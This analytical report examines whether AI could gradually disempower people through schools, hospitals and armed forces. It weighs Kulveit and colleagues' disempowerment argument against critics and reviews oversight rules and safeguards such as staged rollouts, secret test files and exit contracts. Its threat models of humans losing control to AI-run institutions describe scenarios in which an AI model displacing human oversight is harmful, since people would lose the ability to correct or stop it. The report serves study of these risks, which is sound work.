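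### Whether schools face the same pressure

Schools face much less pressure of this kind. Most American public schools draw their pupils from a fixed area and receive public money whether or not they use AI. The New York and Los Angeles school districts could take generative AI away from pupils without a neighbouring district putting them out of business. Private schools and universities compete for fees, so they face more pressure and might feel they had to advertise AI tutoring before they knew whether it worked.

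Competition is stronger among pupils. In the Turkish experiment, those with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice and worse in the exam. If a teacher counts homework towards the final grade, a pupil who works unaided may get lower marks than classmates who have learned less. But a teacher can set rules for the whole class, while a commander cannot set them for the enemy. Grading work done in class would remove most of the incentive to use a chatbot, and many teachers have already begun to require more of this work.

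Governments could still push schools to adopt AI for fear that other countries will have better-trained workers. South Korea's retreat from AI textbooks suggests that a government can resist this pressure, or at least that voters sometimes care more about other things.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Competition can make institutions delegate more to AI than they would like, but people could still influence what those institutions do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence would also decline. They cite MacInnes and others, who argue that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

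#### Institutions need people's work and consent

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of a few powerful groups. Companies also rely mostly on people as workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

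The history supports this premise, but the link does not always hold. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a strong democracy, probably in part because it built its political institutions before it found oil. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet governments take care not to offend them because they vote. Legal rights can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. It is less clear whether they would still do so if nobody needed the labour of most of the population, because today's workers expect to become pensioners and so have a reason to defend pensioners' rights.

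#### AI could reduce this need

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace people rather than help them, because a company can copy software in moments, while a new specialist takes years to train. Employers must also pay taxes on wages and follow labour laws when they hire a nurse, but not when they buy a program.

In schools and hospitals, AI has so far mostly changed what staff do. In Sweden's breast-screening trial, for example, it saved radiologists' time but did not replace them. This evidence does not show what would happen if AI could do nearly everything a radiologist does.

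Rising wages in the early stages of automation would not rule out people losing economic influence later. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do all the work. The model assumes that the share of tasks only people can do will fall to zero within a fixed time, which sceptics dispute.

Governments' need for consent is clearest in their armed forces. A government that wants to fire on protesters depends on soldiers who may refuse, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order. Weapons that needed few operators would weaken this protection. Present systems reduce the number of people who could refuse in some roles, but they still depend on the cooperation of many pilots, mechanics and analysts.

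#### Influence over the economy, culture and the state could decline together

A society that loses influence in one area might use another to win it back, for example by voting for higher taxes on companies that replace their workers. Kulveit and colleagues think this could fail because economic power can also shape politics and culture. The tobacco industry used its money to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profited from automation could do the same.

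A remedy may also shift the problem elsewhere. If people lost their wages and the government supported them, they would depend more on the government while it depended less on their taxes. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would need more power over what they could read.

Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test. Kulveit and colleagues observe that ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a movement that badly harmed its followers tended to weaken as they did. AI systems that wrote, chose and promoted material could keep spreading harmful ideas that had few human followers. This is conceivable, but the ideas would affect a school or an army only if people acted on them or AI also ran those institutions.

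In the milder version of the scenario, people remain rich and safe while their choices matter less and less. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this loss of influence with measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made by AI and the complexity of new laws. These measures need careful interpretation, since laws can become more complex for many reasons, but they would make the hypothesis easier to disprove.

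### When speed creates more dependence

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "erosion of control" that depends more on how fast institutions work than on what they need. Once some companies run at the speed of AI, others need AI to keep up. For example, if an insurer's program answered every appeal within a second and closed the case after an hour without a reply, a hospital would soon need its own program to respond. People who tried to oversee the process would mainly find that they could no longer follow what was happening.

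They compare the result to a power grid, which people could not switch off without enormous harm. The comparison also reveals a gap in the argument, because modern societies depend almost completely on electricity, yet engineers still run the grid and governments still regulate it. People can depend on a system and still be able to change how it works. Dependence becomes a loss of control only if nobody understands the system well enough to redirect it, or if those who do have no reason to listen to anyone else. Models of lock-in explain how dependence might persist, but not why people would lose the ability to change the system.

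Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate how long such a process would take. In the simulations, governments that treat human deliberation as an undesirable delay permanently lose the capacity for it within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures deserve very little weight as forecasts, because they describe an imagined world after AI has matched people at most work, and Sahoo did not measure any real government's decline.

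### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that increases the danger. In his view, they treat the public as onlookers and neglect the conflicts that new technology has repeatedly caused. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI may be better able to organise, because many would be highly skilled professionals.

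He also doubts that change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects backlash in some places, tighter rules in others, and perhaps disempowerment in a few. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect its development.

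School policy gives his objection some support. Parents in New York forced the city to withdraw its first proposal for AI rules, and protests led Google to change its plans for schools. These victories were fairly easy because schools did not yet depend on the tools. Jedlička himself expects that people whose jobs came to depend on AI would form a bloc to defend it.

Resistance can also fail. The machine-breakers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct effect was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had considered part of his objection in 2025, arguing that AI could help a government predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička mentions this argument but thinks they give conflict far too small a role.

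Whether resistance works depends largely on when it happens. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023 because the studios still needed them. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to shrink. Widespread protest while AI is still replacing few people would therefore be good evidence for Jedlička's view, but protest might change little if it came only after most workers had lost their bargaining power.

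The two sides also differ over what would happen to a country that was slower to delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it would become poorer and weaker than the others, so the most powerful states would be those whose citizens had the least influence. That would follow if delegation brought a large advantage, but the more cautious country might do better if hasty delegation were harmful, as in the game with unreliable weapons.

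Jedlička does not say how likely each branch is or what would lead to one rather than another. He accepts that some branches may end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique is a strong reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not justify dismissing the possibility.

### AI as a normal technology

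The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change and lasting human control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades, and that supervising AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, according to a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They reject the idea that AI is harmless or that its effects are predictable.

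They argue that change will be slow because it happens in several stages, which Narayanan sets out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on the essay. In a hospital, a company would first have to train a model and then build a product that worked with patients' records. Doctors would have to learn to use it, and the hospital might have to change its staffing or wait for a new law on liability. A better model does little to speed up the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the failure to modernise it has been very costly.

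Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have many chances to intervene, because AI causes benefits and harms when institutions use it, not when companies develop it. They do not think self-improving AI would change this, since the main limits lie outside the software. They also believe people can control AI without first making sure it shares their goals.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it is enough even if it doesn't share human goals. The share of American doctors who used AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, which gives the first objection some support. The early spread of the Epic Sepsis Model also shows that safety concerns do not always slow adoption. But medicine can adopt AI quickly and still change slowly. Many doctors use AI mainly for summaries and paperwork,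 and far fewer hospitals seem to have reorganised their work around it.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes a different criticism, which is that AI may be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Software might take thirty years to spread through a health service and still end up making judgements that earlier machines left to doctors.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to another critic, Thompson, who accepted much of their economic argument but not their views on safety. They explain that the two arguments are separate. Their forecast for jobs depends on AI spreading slowly, while their approach to misuse depends on resilience, meaning defences throughout society rather than a single barrier.

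Gradual disempowerment could take decades, so slow diffusion is only a weak objection to it. Slow diffusion gives people time to notice the problem, but they still have to act. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". The more important disagreement is about whether supervising AI will amount to real control. Experiments in which people followed wrong advice are a reason to doubt that it will, although institutions can also limit what the software can do, and those limits don't depend on anyone's vigilance.

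### Whether local harms could add up

A hospital that cannot read scans without software has lost control of one task. Chin and colleagues point out that a society can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A health ministry could still decide which diseases to screen for, find out how many tumours the hospital missed and pay for a new supplier. Control would be lost overall only if ministries, parliaments and courts could no longer set goals, learn what was happening or make institutions respond.

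Local harms could spread upwards if these bodies depended on the same systems. For instance, a ministry might rely on AI to analyse hospital errors after its last independent statisticians had retired. The table sets out what would have to be true in each sector and how well the evidence supports each step.

| | Schools | Hospitals | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have to be true | Most people leave school unable to judge AI's advice, and governments no longer need educated citizens | Health services cannot change or replace their systems, and patients and voters can no longer make them try | Commanders cannot restrain their own systems, or rulers can use force without many people's consent |
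| Evidenced | Pupils can finish work with AI and learn little from it | Doctors often follow wrong advice, and some software has spread before independent testing | Planners use AI to prepare targets, and officials cite competition as a reason for speed |
| Plausible | Whole age groups get too little practice in thinking for themselves | Hospitals train too few specialists to return to unaided work | Rivals give up human approval because each expects the other to |
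| Speculative | Governments stop caring whether most people are educated | Elections and courts no longer affect how hospitals treat patients | A government can stay in power without loyal soldiers |

The best evidence is about individuals, and it becomes weaker as the argument moves to whole societies. A conclusion that needs several uncertain steps is usually less likely than any one of them. If five steps each had a 70% chance of being true and were independent, all five would be true only 17% of the time. But if the steps tended to be true together, because very capable AI would make all of them more likely, the chance could be as high as 70%. Such figures are largely guesswork. Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control and die out as a result, but this was a personal judgement rather than a calculation from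 data.

An overall loss of human control would take longest to come about through schools, because any effect on voters' judgement would take a generation and competition between schools is weak. Hospitals could become dependent on AI sooner, but their patients would keep their votes and most of their other rights.

Of the three sectors, the military has the shortest path to a loss of human control. If a school delegates its marking to AI, parents can still vote for a different policy, but a government that no longer needed its soldiers' consent to use force could ignore the vote. It would still need people to build, repair and supply its weapons, unless AI and robots had taken over that work too.

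## Rules and practices meant to keep people in control

Laws, contracts and working habits can counter some of the risks of rapid adoption, but few counter more than one. A rule requiring a doctor to approve every prescription does not maintain the doctor's own prescribing skills. An exit clause protects a hospital against a bad supplier but does not make staff check the software's advice more carefully.

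### Oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. A school or hospital that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

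This covers most of what meaningful human control requires, but the Act sets no minimum time for a decision. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority to overrule the software, but send her two hundred alerts a shift, leaving her little time to judge each one.

The oversight duty does not apply yet. Most high-risk uses were due to come under it in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date depends on the use:

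| Use | Status under the Act | Oversight duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who gets a place at a school or university | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Evaluating what pupils have learned, as marking software does | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Watching for cheating during exams | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Drafting lesson plans | Generally not high-risk | No date |
| Deciding who is eligible for public health care, or ranking emergency patients | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
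| Reading scans, in a medical device that needs outside approval | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Purely military uses | Outside the Act | No date |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields with the earlier date and gives the later date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, which describes the political agreement of May 2026, puts medical devices in the later group.

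The entry on cheating covers behaviour during tests, so it may not cover a detector that a teacher uses on homework essays, even though wrongly flagging an essay can harm the pupil just as much.

The Act also mostly exempts systems on the market before the deadline, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The cut-off for older systems has moved with the main dates, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A private hospital therefore has longer to install software that may never have to meet the oversight rules.

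Nobody can yet know whether the duty improves oversight. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may be its weakest part, since doctors in the Pakistani trial could still be misled by bad advice after a 20-hour course.

### Oversight in American medicine

A 2016 American statute exempts software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. For example, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. Its maker must also intend doctors to check the basis for its advice instead of relying primarily on it, as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains. Tools for patients generally remain regulated, according to the training provider CITI Program.

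The review criterion concerns how the maker intends doctors to use the program, but doctors may use it differently. A program could escape regulation by displaying its sources even if busy doctors accepted its advice without opening any of them. Michael Pfeffer, the chief information officer of Stanford Health Care, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* that doctors increasingly trust AI and are not going to check every summary and citation.

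In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a revised interpretation of the criteria, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the 2022 version imposed conditions not in the statute. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, and that its commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

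Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach and notes that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day.

Exempting simple tools, such as a program that lists drug interactions, is reasonable because a doctor can check their output against a reference book. When tools give more complex advice, the exemption leaves testing to hospitals, which may not do it, as the Epic Sepsis Model showed.

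### American rules on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main safeguard for autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the source of its "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard. The directive requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before units receive them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth that the procedures also ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a limited area and allow people to end an attack.

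Repeating the review after a large change is valuable because tests of the old software may reveal little about the new version. But outsiders can hardly tell how often reviews happen. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the rules had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Either no project had met the conditions for a review, or the Pentagon had waived the review, as the deputy defense secretary may do "in cases of urgent military need". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon was still saying little about reviews four years later.

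Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver and tell them the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The directive is under revision. President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it and called for a review every year, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Gallego asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. An update would not necessarily weaken the directive, and Tan argues that its definitions need updating.

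Because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive within months, some senators want to put parts of it into law. A bill described in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* would require human judgement and make the Pentagon report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. It does not specify what counts as human judgement, so giving an officer 20 seconds per target might still satisfy it. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include such limits in the annual defence act.

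### What ten Pentagon projects reported

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave a rare account of how the Pentagon applies its six "Responsible AI" tenets. The tenets date from 2021 and cover matters such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included systems that recognise targets automatically.

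Most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) words the first finding more strongly, saying that no requirements matched the tenets in those four cases. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, which may be a good sign, since teams that look for risks usually find some.

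GAO looked at ten projects, fewer than 3% of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon reported in February 2026. If it had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. GAO did not choose them at random, so even that range is unreliable. Some projects were also at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not have decided how to monitor them.

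The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a restructuring. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during that gap.

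Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. Their meaning has also changed. GAO reports that under the January 2026 strategy, responsible AI means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This definition covers which models officials should buy, but not how to supervise them. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

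### Keeping skills in use

No law described here requires doctors, teachers or officers to keep practising without AI. Institutions that want them to do so have three main options.

One practice is to make people judge a case before they see the AI's answer. A radiologist would record her own rating of a mammogram, then look at the software's and decide whether to change hers. She practises the whole skill, and the hospital gets a record of how well she does alone. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs that make people think before accepting advice, using decisions about the nutrients in meals. Together, the three designs made people rely less on wrong advice than simply showing them an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so staff might look for ways around them. The experiment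 did not involve doctors, and it measured reliance on advice over a short session, so it cannot show whether the practice preserves skill.

The second option is for staff to work regularly without the software. A colonoscopy unit might switch it off for 5% of procedures. Suppose the unit does 1,000 procedures a year, and its doctors find adenomas in 34% of patients with the software and 28% without it, as long as they stay in practice. With the software off for those procedures, doctors would miss adenomas in about three more patients a year. If the hospital lost the software for a whole year, doctors who had stayed in practice would find adenomas in about 60 more patients than doctors whose unaided rate had fallen to 22%. Regular unaided work is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above about 5% a year.

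This calculation holds only if one unaided procedure in twenty is enough to preserve the skill, which nobody seems to have shown. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and still found fewer adenomas on those days than they had before it was introduced. Practising on recorded videos would avoid the harm to patients, but might not prepare a doctor to search a real bowel.

The third option is an outage drill, in which a ward might work for half a day from paper records and without its warning software, while extra staff stand by to protect patients. A drill can reveal practical gaps, such as a missing telephone list or a drug chart that only the software can print. It is less useful for maintaining judgement, because a few hours a year give people little practice in reading scans.

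*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that American hospitals have begun adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). These precautions are sensible, but there does not seem to be a trial showing that having doctors judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, scheduling unaided work or running outage drills preserves their skill or improves patients' health.

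The evidence for changing the software itself is better. In the Turkish school experiment, the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm to exam results, without teachers having to supervise each exchange. A similar tool for trainee radiologists might prompt them to say where they would look next before it marks anything on the scan, though it would need its own trial.

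### Catching faults before they spread

Hospitals often involve doctors in choosing and testing AI but report less about doctors' role once it is in use. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use, none of which reported a formal way for doctors to oversee the system after launch. Some hospitals may have had one without mentioning it, so the review does not show that oversight disappears, as the article claims.

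In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Ashish Atreja says that most organisations have no way to monitor AI models continuously. Atreja, a former hospital information chief, now runs a health AI company and has a commercial interest in the subject. In the same article, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University recommends automating regular checks, because companies frequently revise systems built on language models.

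A hospital can do one such check before using an update on patients. Suppose it keeps a file of old scans that include 100 known tumours, of which the current software finds about 90. The hospital runs each update on the same file and rejects any that finds fewer than 85. An update as good as the current version would fail by chance about 4% of the time, and one that could find only 75% of tumours would pass about 1% of the time. The main advantage of this check over asking doctors to notice that the software has become worse is that it needs no extra vigilance from them.

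The file has to stay secret from the supplier, or the supplier could tune the software to it. Its scans have to resemble those of the hospital's current patients, so staff must keep adding new cases. It must also include healthy scans, because software that marked a tumour on every scan would find all 100 tumours.

The next step is a staged rollout, in which two of a hospital's twenty departments might use the update for a month before the others get it. The hospital should write down in advance what result would make it stop the rollout. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the update may explain away each bad result. Under such a rule, Utah's staged prescription pilot might return to checking every case after two dangerous renewals.

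Releasing an update in stages works best against faults that appear immediately, such as the one behind the CrowdStrike outage. It helps less with slow harm, such as trainees never learning a skill, because every department would have the update long before the harm appeared.

The EU AI Act requires makers to monitor high-risk AI systems after sale, though recent amendments revised those requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Pentagon's new rules for AI-assisted programming require a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used, MeriTalk reports. If one version later proves faulty, the department can look up which programs that version helped write.

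### Contracts that allow an exit

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. A hospital could ask for the right to refuse an update, export its data in a format that other software can read, and keep the old version running while it moves to another supplier. It could also insist on notice before a supplier adds AI to a product the hospital already uses. Many of the schools in the PowerSchool breach had failed to get even basic privacy and security terms.

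The Pentagon's programming rules require approved AI services to guarantee that they will not use government data or prompts to train public or outside models, and to let designated officials audit their use. These terms protect secrets and help the Pentagon check a service, but do not by themselves make the service easy to replace.

President Trump's June memorandum directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy, with waivers of no more than a year. An agency may therefore have to drop a supplier on a schedule set by politics, whether or not it has a substitute. This gives agencies a reason to prepare for a switch, but it may also discourage companies from setting limits on how armed forces use their models.

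Buyers of AI could learn from each other which contract terms work. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the audit office GAO, recommends that federal agencies collect and apply lessons from buying AI. Internal policies bar some agencies, including the Pentagon, from collecting such lessons, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

There is little evidence on how well exit clauses work for AI, partly because few institutions have tried to use one. The school moratoriums of 2026 mostly removed tools that schools could do without. A hospital could test whether it could use its exit clause by running one department on a rival product, or on none, for a week before renewing the contract.

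### Rules that bind rivals

A safeguard against competitive pressure has to bind every competitor. The EU's oversight duty can do this for hospitals and software companies within the EU market, because a company that follows the rules will not lose sales there to one that ignores them. The duty excludes military uses, so it cannot bind armies.

The main international effort to set rules for autonomous weapons has been a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, which makes a strong agreement hard to reach. But a treaty without the leading military powers would leave them as worried about each other as before.

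Checking compliance would also be hard, because a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. States could more easily agree on limits that others can observe, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from cities, or on a hotline for reporting accidents. These measures might stop one malfunction from starting a battle, though they would not restore human approval.

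### Whether safeguards cancel the gain

The main objection to safeguards is that they use up the time AI saves. Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes for a case on her own and 6 with software. If she judges the case herself first and then compares her answer with the software's, she needs 11 minutes.

| Cases judged first | Average time per case | Time saving that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 100% |
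| One in ten | 6.5 minutes | 88% |
| Half | 8.5 minutes | 38% |
| All | 11 minutes | None |

The objection therefore holds against a rule that covers every case, but is much weaker against one that covers a sample. Judging a sample of cases can keep people in practice and measure their skill, though it cannot catch errors in the other cases. A hospital might require staff to judge every case first only where a mistake could kill a patient.

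Sweden's breast-screening trial is the best evidence that a safeguard can keep most of the benefit of automation. A second radiologist still read the riskiest mammograms, yet radiologists' overall workload fell by 44%. The trial did not test how radiologists would cope with a faulty update to the AI.

AI can also add to the demands on staff time. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia used AI to search a year of brain scans for signs of disease, and its information chief says the team is too small to handle everything the software finds. Pfeffer wants hospitals to calculate, before introducing a tool, how many extra specialists it will require. In the same discussion, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that people are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms and that relying on a human in the loop for safety is "not sustainable". His objection to constant human checking doesn't rule out testing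 software before each update.

A more radical objection holds that human involvement will soon make care worse. According to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* argued in August 2026 that AI alone is likely to do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors with or without AI. Two of its writers, the head of a health AI company and a venture capitalist, may profit if hospitals agree. Still, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed give the argument some support, since adding a person usually reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person at the task. If the prediction is right, asking doctors to approve each case will become a poor safeguard, and hospitals will need independent tests, limits on what the software can do and a way to treat patients when it fails.

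In its 2022 plan, the Pentagon treats responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the grounds that soldiers are more willing to use systems they have reason to trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI". Neither claim comes with supporting measurements.

In a more recent memorandum on defences against drones, the Pentagon tells officials to count delays as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test results, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days. An undefended base is in real danger from drones, and the memorandum permits faster approval only where tests support a low or manageable risk. However, an official who refuses a request must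 document the reason and send it to a central task force. If approving takes less explanation than refusing, officials may approve systems they doubt.
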